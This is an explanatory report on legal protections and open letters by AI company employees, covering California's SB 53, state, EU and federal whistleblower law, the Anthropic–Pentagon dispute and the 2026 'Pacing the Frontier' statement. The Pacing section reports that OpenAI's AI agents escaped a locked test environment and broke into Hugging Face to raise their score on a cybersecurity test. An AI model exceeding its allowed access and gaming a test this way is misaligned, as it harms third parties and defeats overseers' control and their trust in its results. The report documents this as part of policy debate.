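The state's penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is small. The maximum fine is $10,000, according to the Institute for Law & AI, while each violation of the transparency rules can cost a company up to $1 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in less than 11 minutes. A lawsuit for damages is a more serious threat, if the employee is willing to bring one.

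### Two employees with the same test result

Suppose the employee with the weapons test works on the team that checks models for this kind of danger. The model has given expert-level help with a chemical weapon that could kill thousands of people, and management has set a launch date. Assessing such risks is his job, so he is a covered employee and can send the results to the attorney general the same day.

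His directors might repeat that a determined person could find the instructions in a library. The law does exclude information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. But he could reply that the model spotted and corrected the tester's mistakes, which a library book can't do. He doesn't have to win this argument, but he does need reasonable cause for his belief.

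A colleague who is working on prices for the launch sees the same results in a shared document. If she sends them to the attorney general as a warning of catastrophe, SB 53 does not protect her, because assessing the danger is not part of her job.

She would be safer reporting a violation, because section 1102.5 protects every employee who reports one. SB 53 requires large companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and forbids them from misleading the public about catastrophic risks. If the company's framework ruled out releasing a model with this result, the release would break the law and she could report it. Before the launch, though, the company might not have violated anything. She could also take the results to her colleague on the testing team and hope he reports them.

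### SB 53 and the four demands

| Demand of June 2024 | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| No gagging of criticism over risk | Bars contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to officials or managers, but leaves clauses against public criticism in force |
| Verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body | Requires large companies to run an anonymous channel and show directors its reports every quarter, with no independent body and no check on anonymity |
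| Culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected | Nothing on what employees may tell the public |
| No retaliation for going public after other processes fail | No protection for going to the press |

SB 1047 would not have met the last two demands either, but its whistleblower clause was stronger than SB 53's in several ways. It covered contractors, and it did not require employees to hold particular jobs to report danger. It set the damage threshold for a catastrophe at $500 million, half the figure in SB 53. State officials could also have published a complaint if they thought the public should know. Under SB 53, the public gets only an anonymised yearly summary from the attorney general, starting in 2027.

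It is hard to tell whether anyone has used the law until the first summary appears. No lawsuit or penalty under the whistleblower chapter seems to have become public by late 2026. That is only weak evidence that employees have stayed silent, since reports to the attorney general are confidential and a successful internal report would probably never become public.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

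New York's general whistleblower statute was already broader than California's law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the statute covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of serious danger to even one person. The state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and seems to add little to this, since the version that became law appears to have no whistleblower section. In its analysis, the California committee wrote that the act protects employees and contractors, but it cited an earlier draft.

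Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. Employees there can also use the state's general Whistleblower Act, whether or not SB 315 covers their concern. Since January 2025, that act has protected good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In either state, the colleague working on prices would have a stronger claim than in California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based.

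The European Union goes furthest. Since 2 August 2026, its 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former employees, as well as relatives who might suffer at work because of a report. The Institute for Law & AI thinks California should have protected relatives too, because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

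Under the directive, a whistleblower may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. No American law on AI comes as close to the Right to Warn letter's fourth demand. The disclosure must concern a breach of EU law, but that could include releasing a model after tests found that it can help people make weapons, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

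The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Someone in San Francisco could use it, but would probably struggle to enforce European whistleblower protections against an American employer.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office blames restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements for discouraging AI employees from going to the government. OpenAI's exit papers had drawn the same complaint.

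The bill would fill the main gaps in SB 53. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of federal law, a security weakness that might let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Both employees in the weapons example would qualify, as would a contractor who ran the test. However, as Bullock and Arnold noted, the bill probably would not protect disclosures to the media.

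By June 2026 the AI Whistleblower Protection Act had six cosponsors, two Republicans and four Democrats, including Brian Schatz, who had led the senators' letter to Altman in 2024. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee to back the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But only one of the health and labour committee's 23 members had cosponsored it, as Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows, and it had not advanced since its introduction.

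In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending in early November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to widen the current federal proposals before passing any of them.

### What preemption would leave

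Congress has been discussing laws that could weaken the state protections through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. The wording of the federal law would determine how much of SB 53's whistleblower chapter still applied.

In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that combined federal whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop models (Semafor, *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*). They later split the draft into separate bills. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Trahan's office (cited in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte also supports the federal whistleblower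 bill, so he at least intends employees to have some protection.

The June draft would have spared general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. SB 53's whistleblower chapter applies only to frontier AI companies, so it would probably be at more risk than section 1102.5 or New York's general statute. California could argue that the chapter regulates how companies treat their employees, not how they build models. A court might have to decide.

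Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among a few congressional offices in autumn 2026, and Politico obtained a copy. The draft would override state rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and the reporting of serious incidents, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which summarises the Politico report. It would also require frontier developers to maintain whistleblower protections. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft lets states keep their own whistleblower laws and that any ambiguous wording favours the states. His statement appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

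If Cimino is right, the man on the testing team could still take his results to California's attorney general. His colleague's protection, however, depends on being able to report a violation, and the draft would displace many of the state rules that a company might violate. Section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law, so she could report a breach of the federal rules that replaced them. If those rules were weak, she would have less to report, even if Congress left California's whistleblower law unchanged.

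Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the legal analysis of Grassley's bill, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some important ways. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Anthropic was offering to give up important state laws in return for some transparency and little enforcement. Cimino replied that the company would revise the preemption section, but said some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing a bill that does not limit regulation.

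In September, Senate leaders were negotiating a different bill that would, in part, stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of the next Congress in November. Democrats have mostly resisted attempts to override state AI laws, so the Congress that convenes in January may be less receptive to preemption than the current one.

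## The 2026 letter by Google and OpenAI employees on military uses

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging both companies not to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic had just refused to allow either use, and the government was threatening to punish it. Employees who wrote letters in 2024 had instead asked for freedom to report danger or for industry-wide safety rules.

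### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In summer 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who later negotiated with the companies, as saying the department had signed "without a lot of specificity". Anthropic said in a court filing, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the department began insisting in September 2025 that it make its model, Claude, available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

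The dispute became public in mid-February 2026. Claude was the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the department was negotiating with the other three companies about adding theirs. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), all three had already agreed to lift their ordinary-user safeguards for unclassified military work.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. The Pentagon then gave the company until 5:01 pm on 27 February to accept. It threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if the company refused, which would shut it out of military work. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies for national defence, to force Anthropic to supply its model without restrictions.

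Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, giving a different reason for each of the two limits. He thought mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democracy even where it was legal. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, because he thought current models were not reliable enough. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

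The Pentagon argued that private companies should not try to control how the military operates, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in a post reproduced by Zeale that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the limits would have restricted the military little, but the department did not want a supplier deciding whether a particular operation had violated them. In that post, Parnell did not address Amodei's example of data that the government can lawfully buy.

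When the deadline came, President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth issued the formal designation on 3 March, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The next day Michael emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" to agreed wording, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported from a court filing. The email suggests that labelling Anthropic a threat to national security was at least partly a bargaining tool.

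### What the signers asked for

The letter was online by 26 February, the day before the deadline. The signers hoped their leaders would "put aside their differences and stand together to continue to refuse" the department's demands for permission to use the companies' models in the two ways Anthropic had ruled out. They did not ask Google or OpenAI to give up other military work.

The signers thought the Pentagon was trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", which would work only if the companies did not know where the others stood. Employees hoped that signing would create "shared understanding and solidarity", according to Lee (2026), who quotes much of the letter.

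The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They verified each signer's employment and let signers keep their names off the public list. An anonymous signer therefore presumably had to reveal her identity to the organisers, but not to her employer or the public. Lee reported that the letter was also open to former employees, but Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that all the signers were verified current employees.

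By 5:30 pm Pacific time on 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Lee counted 176 and 47 soon afterwards. When the total had passed 450, Engadget reported that about half the signers had given their names, but did not break that share down by company. On 28 February, the day after the deadline, mr-branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reported 573 signers from Google and 93 from OpenAI. The total later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

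Google's 573 signers were about 0.3 per cent of its roughly 187,000 employees. OpenAI's 93 were at least 0.9 per cent of its workforce of fewer than 10,000. These are small shares, but only 15 OpenAI employees had signed the statement supporting SB 1047. Signers were also more willing to give their names than in June 2024, when only one of the five current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter did. It probably helped that they were asking their employers to "continue" a refusal, not accusing them of anything.

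More than 100 Google employees sent a separate letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for similar limits on its Gemini models, according to Fortune (2026). That letter went to only one company, so it could do little about the fear that a rival would give in.

### Two companies and one customer

A company can remove a non-disparagement clause from its contracts regardless of what its rivals do, but the effect of refusing a customer depends heavily on whether a rival accepts that customer.

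Suppose companies A and B both want to keep the two limits, and the Pentagon privately asks each to drop them. If both refuse, the Pentagon has no other supplier and accepts the limits. This is the best outcome for both companies, and each scores 3 points. If both give in, they keep some business but lose the limits, and each scores 1 point. If only one gives in, it gets all the business without the limits and scores 2 points, while the other loses its contract and scores 0.

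| | B refuses | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| A gives in | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B will refuse, refusing is worth 1.2 points to A on average (0.4 × 3) and giving in is worth 1.4 (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1), so A gives in. If A puts the chance at 60 per cent, refusing is worth 1.8 and giving in 1.6, so A refuses. The Pentagon could therefore get both companies to give in just by making each doubt the other, even though both would rather refuse together. Reliable information about each other's positions would solve the problem.

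But it would not help if the companies cared more about beating each other. Suppose that being the only one to give in is worth 4 points instead of 2. A then does better by giving in, whatever B does, so learning that B will refuse does not change A's decision. The signers assumed that their leaders valued the limits more than winning a contract that a rival had lost.

There is some evidence that the Pentagon encouraged this kind of doubt. A senior official said the administration was confident that OpenAI and Google would accept "all lawful use", but Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that people familiar with the talks said this was not nearly so clear. Michael described the aim more innocently, as getting all four companies to "the same baseline". The Pentagon may have wanted uniform terms without intending to divide the companies,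 although the pressure on each company would be similar either way.

The real case also involved more than two companies. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026), so a joint refusal by Google and OpenAI would not have left the military without a supplier. It could still have hurt the military, because officials admitted that Claude's competitors were behind in specialised government uses. The signatures showed what some employees thought, but the companies needed to know what each other's executives would do.

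### What OpenAI agreed

Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on 27 February that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to an internal memo that Engadget cites. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon the same day, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the agreement and some of the contract's wording. OpenAI thought the military needed strong AI models, and it also wanted to calm relations between the government and the AI companies. It had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every company and opposed the designation of Anthropic. It claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's original contract.

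OpenAI's contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", the standard that Anthropic had rejected. It bars the military from using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI said that changes in law or policy would not weaken the contract, because it refers to the rules as they exist today. But the wording OpenAI first published gives a date for only one of those rules, a Pentagon directive on testing autonomous weapons.

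OpenAI relied more on engineering. It would run the models only in its own cloud deployment, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. It would also keep control of its safety systems and have its own staff involved. These measures could well stop the uses the signers feared, but they are not the same as refusing permission for those uses.

The original surveillance terms ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seems to allow monitoring with some constraints. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban expressly covers commercially acquired personal data, which Amodei had pointed out as a gap. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. The amended clause comes close to what the signers wanted, although the meaning of words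 such as "intentionally" could be disputed.

The signers cannot claim much credit for the amendment. By then OpenAI also faced a backlash from users, who had pushed Claude above ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI also did not do what the signers had asked for in the days that mattered most. It may have obtained similar limits, but it signed a separate deal while the government was punishing Anthropic for insisting on them.

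### What Google agreed

Google held out two months longer. On 27 April it amended its contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. The same day, more than 560 Google employees published a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. News of the deal came out within hours, The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported.

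Google's terms are further from the February letter's demands than OpenAI's are. The contract reportedly says that the technology isn't intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, which is weaker than a ban on those uses. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to a report by The Information cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) adds that Google has no veto over how the military uses its models. These details come from press reports because Google, unlike OpenAI, has not published the wording.

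Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reported that a Google spokesperson called the arrangement "a responsible approach to supporting national security" and said the company still believed that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google had acted on a similar belief in February, when it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, but it had dropped its own ban on AI for weapons and surveillance a year earlier.

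The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. The department soon announced classified deals with seven companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia but not Anthropic, according to a report copied by techyes. With that many suppliers, one or two companies that refuse have much less power over the terms.

### The employees' brief and the courts

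Anthropic sued on 9 March. Within hours, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Dean, asked in a personal capacity to file an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards* (Zeff, 2026) quotes their warning that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness.

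The government had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to challenge its actions in two courts. In California, where the employees filed their brief, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and wrote that they appeared to be "designed to punish Anthropic", according to FedScoop. On 27 August she struck down the designation under one of the laws, which applies to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She ruled that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary. The employees got the result they wanted, but their brief may have had little to do with it, since this part of the ruling depended on the statute's definition.

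The second law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor for honestly enforcing restrictions it disliked.

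If the ruling stands, Google or OpenAI would take a bigger risk by doing what their employees asked. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. But the appeals court noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

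## The Pacing the Frontier statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of two short paragraphs and one request to the US government. In February, Google and OpenAI employees had worried that either company would give in to the Pentagon if it expected the other to. The July signers saw the same problem in the wider race to build better AI, where any company or country that slows down alone can expect to fall behind. This time many of their bosses agreed. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and OpenAI helped with the wording.

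### The argument and the request

The signers started from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. In this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems would do much of the work of designing and training their successors. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, wrote beside his signature that the models were doing more of this work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. He did not know whether or where the speed-up would stop.

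The signers saw "a real risk" that AI systems would improve faster than people could understand or control them. Society might then need "the option to buy time" to deal with new dangers and strengthen oversight. But competition discourages anyone from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signers therefore asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

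Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes two disclosures from that summer that made the argument easier to believe. In June Anthropic said that Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and called for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide. A week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

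Some news reports got the request wrong. A CNN story, which ABC7 carried as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), opened by reporting that top staff had urged the government to slow AI development. The signers had asked the government to help prepare ways to slow down, in case the world needs them later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed even though he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.

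Other signers did want to slow down, which may explain some of the confusion. Leo Gao of OpenAI feared an "intelligence explosion", in which AI's ability to create better AI grows like a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague David Clyde feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. But they wrote this in their own comments, which the other signers had not agreed to.

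### What the request leaves open

The signers named the government that should act, but did not specify which tools it should develop, which countries should join, what should trigger a slowdown or when the work should be finished. If the Commerce Department gave a university a small grant to study ways of monitoring AI chips and sent two officials to a conference abroad, the White House could claim that it had granted the request, and the signers could reply that it had hardly started. The employees who asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 could not have had this dispute with him, because only his signature would have granted their request.

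A pacing agreement would need some way for rivals to check on each other. An inspector might, for example, rerun a sample of a company's computing work and see whether it matches what the company declared. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligent AI with current methods, have found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if a company reports enough detail about them. Governments would still have to agree on who may inspect and what happens to a company that fails an inspection.

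The signers disagreed about most of these questions in their comments, which akrolsmir copied to GitHub (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted more of the research directed at safety, but did not want less research overall. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, warned that arbitrary thresholds could stifle innovation without capturing the real risks. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worried that rules for publicly released models would push the most advanced systems into private use, where fewer people could examine them.

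Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, thought that American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was the greater danger. Lauren Deason of Meta wrote that "much more clarity will be needed" on what pacing means.

### The signers

The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement had 1,134 signers on the day it came out. Notebookcheck found 1,293 on the morning of 30 July, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 1,324 on 2 August.

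Almost half of the first signers worked at Anthropic. The table combines the company totals in akrolsmir's copy with slightly later counts by Andrew Trask, who compared them with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signers in the copy of 28 July | Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
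| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not given | not given | not given |
| Other companies | 18 | not given | not given | not given |

The percentages are rough. Google's signers included people from outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, so probably fewer than 1.9 per cent of DeepMind's staff had signed.

Besides Dario Amodei, the signers from Anthropic included his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Another signer was John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Ilya Sutskever, by then at Safe Superintelligence, had signed by the end of July. xAI was the only leading company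 not represented among the signers.

Some of the signers had disagreed about the Right to Warn letter in 2024. Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler had signed it, while Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had thought it asked for far too much. Achiam was still cautious, writing that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive". He might not have signed a request that specified them.

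### When the chief executive signs too

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Anthropic said it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. On 29 July Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

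An employee has little reason to fear that her company will punish her for signing a statement her chief executive has signed, but her signature then reveals little about what she thinks of the company. One Anthropic engineer might believe the company is training new models recklessly fast, while another believes it is as careful as competition allows. Both could readily sign *Pacing the Frontier*, and their signatures wouldn't show which view each held.

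A chief executive's signature might also put pressure on staff to add theirs. There is little sign of this at Anthropic, where about nine in ten employees had not signed by the end of the first day. Across all the companies, 267 of the first 1,134 signers stayed anonymous, including many at Anthropic. Fear of Amodei seems an unlikely reason for those at Anthropic, since he had signed himself. They may have wanted to avoid public attention, or considered how a future employer would view their signing.

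The 62 signers from Meta came closer to contradicting their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, although Zhao's signature gave them some protection. On the day the statement came out, Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. He also told the New York Times that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". Meta declined to comment on the statement.

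The comments are better evidence of dissent than the signatures. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Her comment is a harsh judgement on her own employer's business, and Amodei had not signed anything like it.

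The executives' signatures are useful evidence about the danger that automated research might get out of control. Executives know their companies' research plans, and they normally have a commercial reason to reassure customers and investors. But they might also hope to gain from regulation, and critics soon accused them of this.

### Praise and criticism

Nolan called the language "notably careful and slightly vague", and suggested that the signers might have been taking the unsettled state of regulation into account. In the previous two months, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of another. The signers asked the government to build on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", which presented their request as an extension of existing policy.

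In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the statement's vagueness was deliberate and right. People could support preparation without agreeing that it was time to slow down, and the word "pace" did not commit them to a pause or a shutdown. They also did not have to endorse any particular view of how AI might kill people. Mowshowitz would have liked blunter language but thought it would have lost too many signatures.

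Nate Soares of MIRI went through the statement clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". Among other things, he objected to its opening, where the signers wrote that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this was "not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, someone would close it immediately, and the engineers would look foolish if they began by praising the better commutes it might bring. He thought the signers should have said that the world may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that sentence but believed the word "stop" would have driven many signers away.

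Tim Fist found that the signers had not specified any interventions or offered evidence that would convince lawmakers. He suggested starting with the government's ability to monitor AI development, more transparency from companies, and better enforcement of chip export controls.

Other critics objected to pacing itself, however precisely it was worded. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signers had asked for an international effort for this reason, but they could not show that China would take part or keep to an agreement. Michael Thiessen of Google was more hopeful, and wrote that China had indicated that it wanted to collaborate on safety.

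Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied that the companies "could just stop". OpenAI's decision to pause some of its own model training after the Hugging Face break-in gives his argument some support. But a short pause is easier for a company than a long one, and the signers were worried about what happens when a company pauses and its rivals continue.

Some critics suspected large companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller ones. The signers had neither proposed such rules nor ruled them out. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who shared the worry about regulatory capture, called his own signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement".

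OpenAI's position was also unclear. It signed a letter of 24 July in which Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies defended open models. A company can support open models in general and still want to slow the most advanced research. But the two letters could conflict over a very capable open model, because no government can easily make people stop using a model once they have copies of it.

### After July

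The closest thing to a direct successor came from state legislators. On 3 September, five legislators who sponsored the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, including Scott Wiener, called on AI companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify independently (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

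The legislators used the phrase "pace the frontier" but did not mention the employees' statement. Their California Senate press release, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, linked the call to new reports on the Hugging Face break-in and to OpenAI's unveiling of GPT-6 Astra. The legislators probably took the phrase from the employees, but their urgency came from these events.

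The legislators addressed the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They wanted the framework immediately. Outsiders could at least check whether it existed, but the legislators did not say what pace would be too fast. Antitrust law may restrict agreements between companies to slow down together, as some of the July signers had pointed out. No framework seems to have become public by early December.

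Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. He proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, setting shared safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and making international agreements. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* criticized the essay much as others had criticized the July statement, saying that pacing "can mean almost anything until somebody attaches a calendar to it". None of the companies had named a model it would delay.

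President Trump rejected a slowdown. He called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. His former AI adviser David Sacks told the companies to slow down if they were worried and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

The administration preferred voluntary arrangements. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes how developers could let intelligence agencies screen their models before release. On 29 September, the companies signed an accord to police themselves at a White House event. In early December, an Axios article, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), found "no new laws, no real enforcement" since Amodei's essay.

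On 30 November Amodei gave some of the specifics missing from the employees' statement. He asked Congress to give the government power to halt the development of dangerous models, and to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Even if training took no time, that wait would limit a company to between four and six such generations of models a year. He also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

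Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large companies could bear its fixed costs more easily than small ones.

Congress was by then negotiating three narrower bills that Amodei supported, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Lawmakers hoped to attach them to defence legislation that had to pass before the end of the year. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips sold abroad. The tracking is meant to enforce export controls, but it would also help a government check whether other countries were keeping to a pacing agreement.

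## What signers have risked and lost

In July 2026, signing an open letter looked fairly safe, at least when the chief executive agreed with it. On 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and by the end of the month members of Congress had accused the company of firing whistleblowers. Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but so had hundreds of her colleagues, and neither she nor OpenAI has said she was fired for signing it. People who sign letters often also talk to outside researchers, resign publicly or refuse to sign exit papers, and the best-documented losses followed from those actions.

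### Money, work and lawsuits

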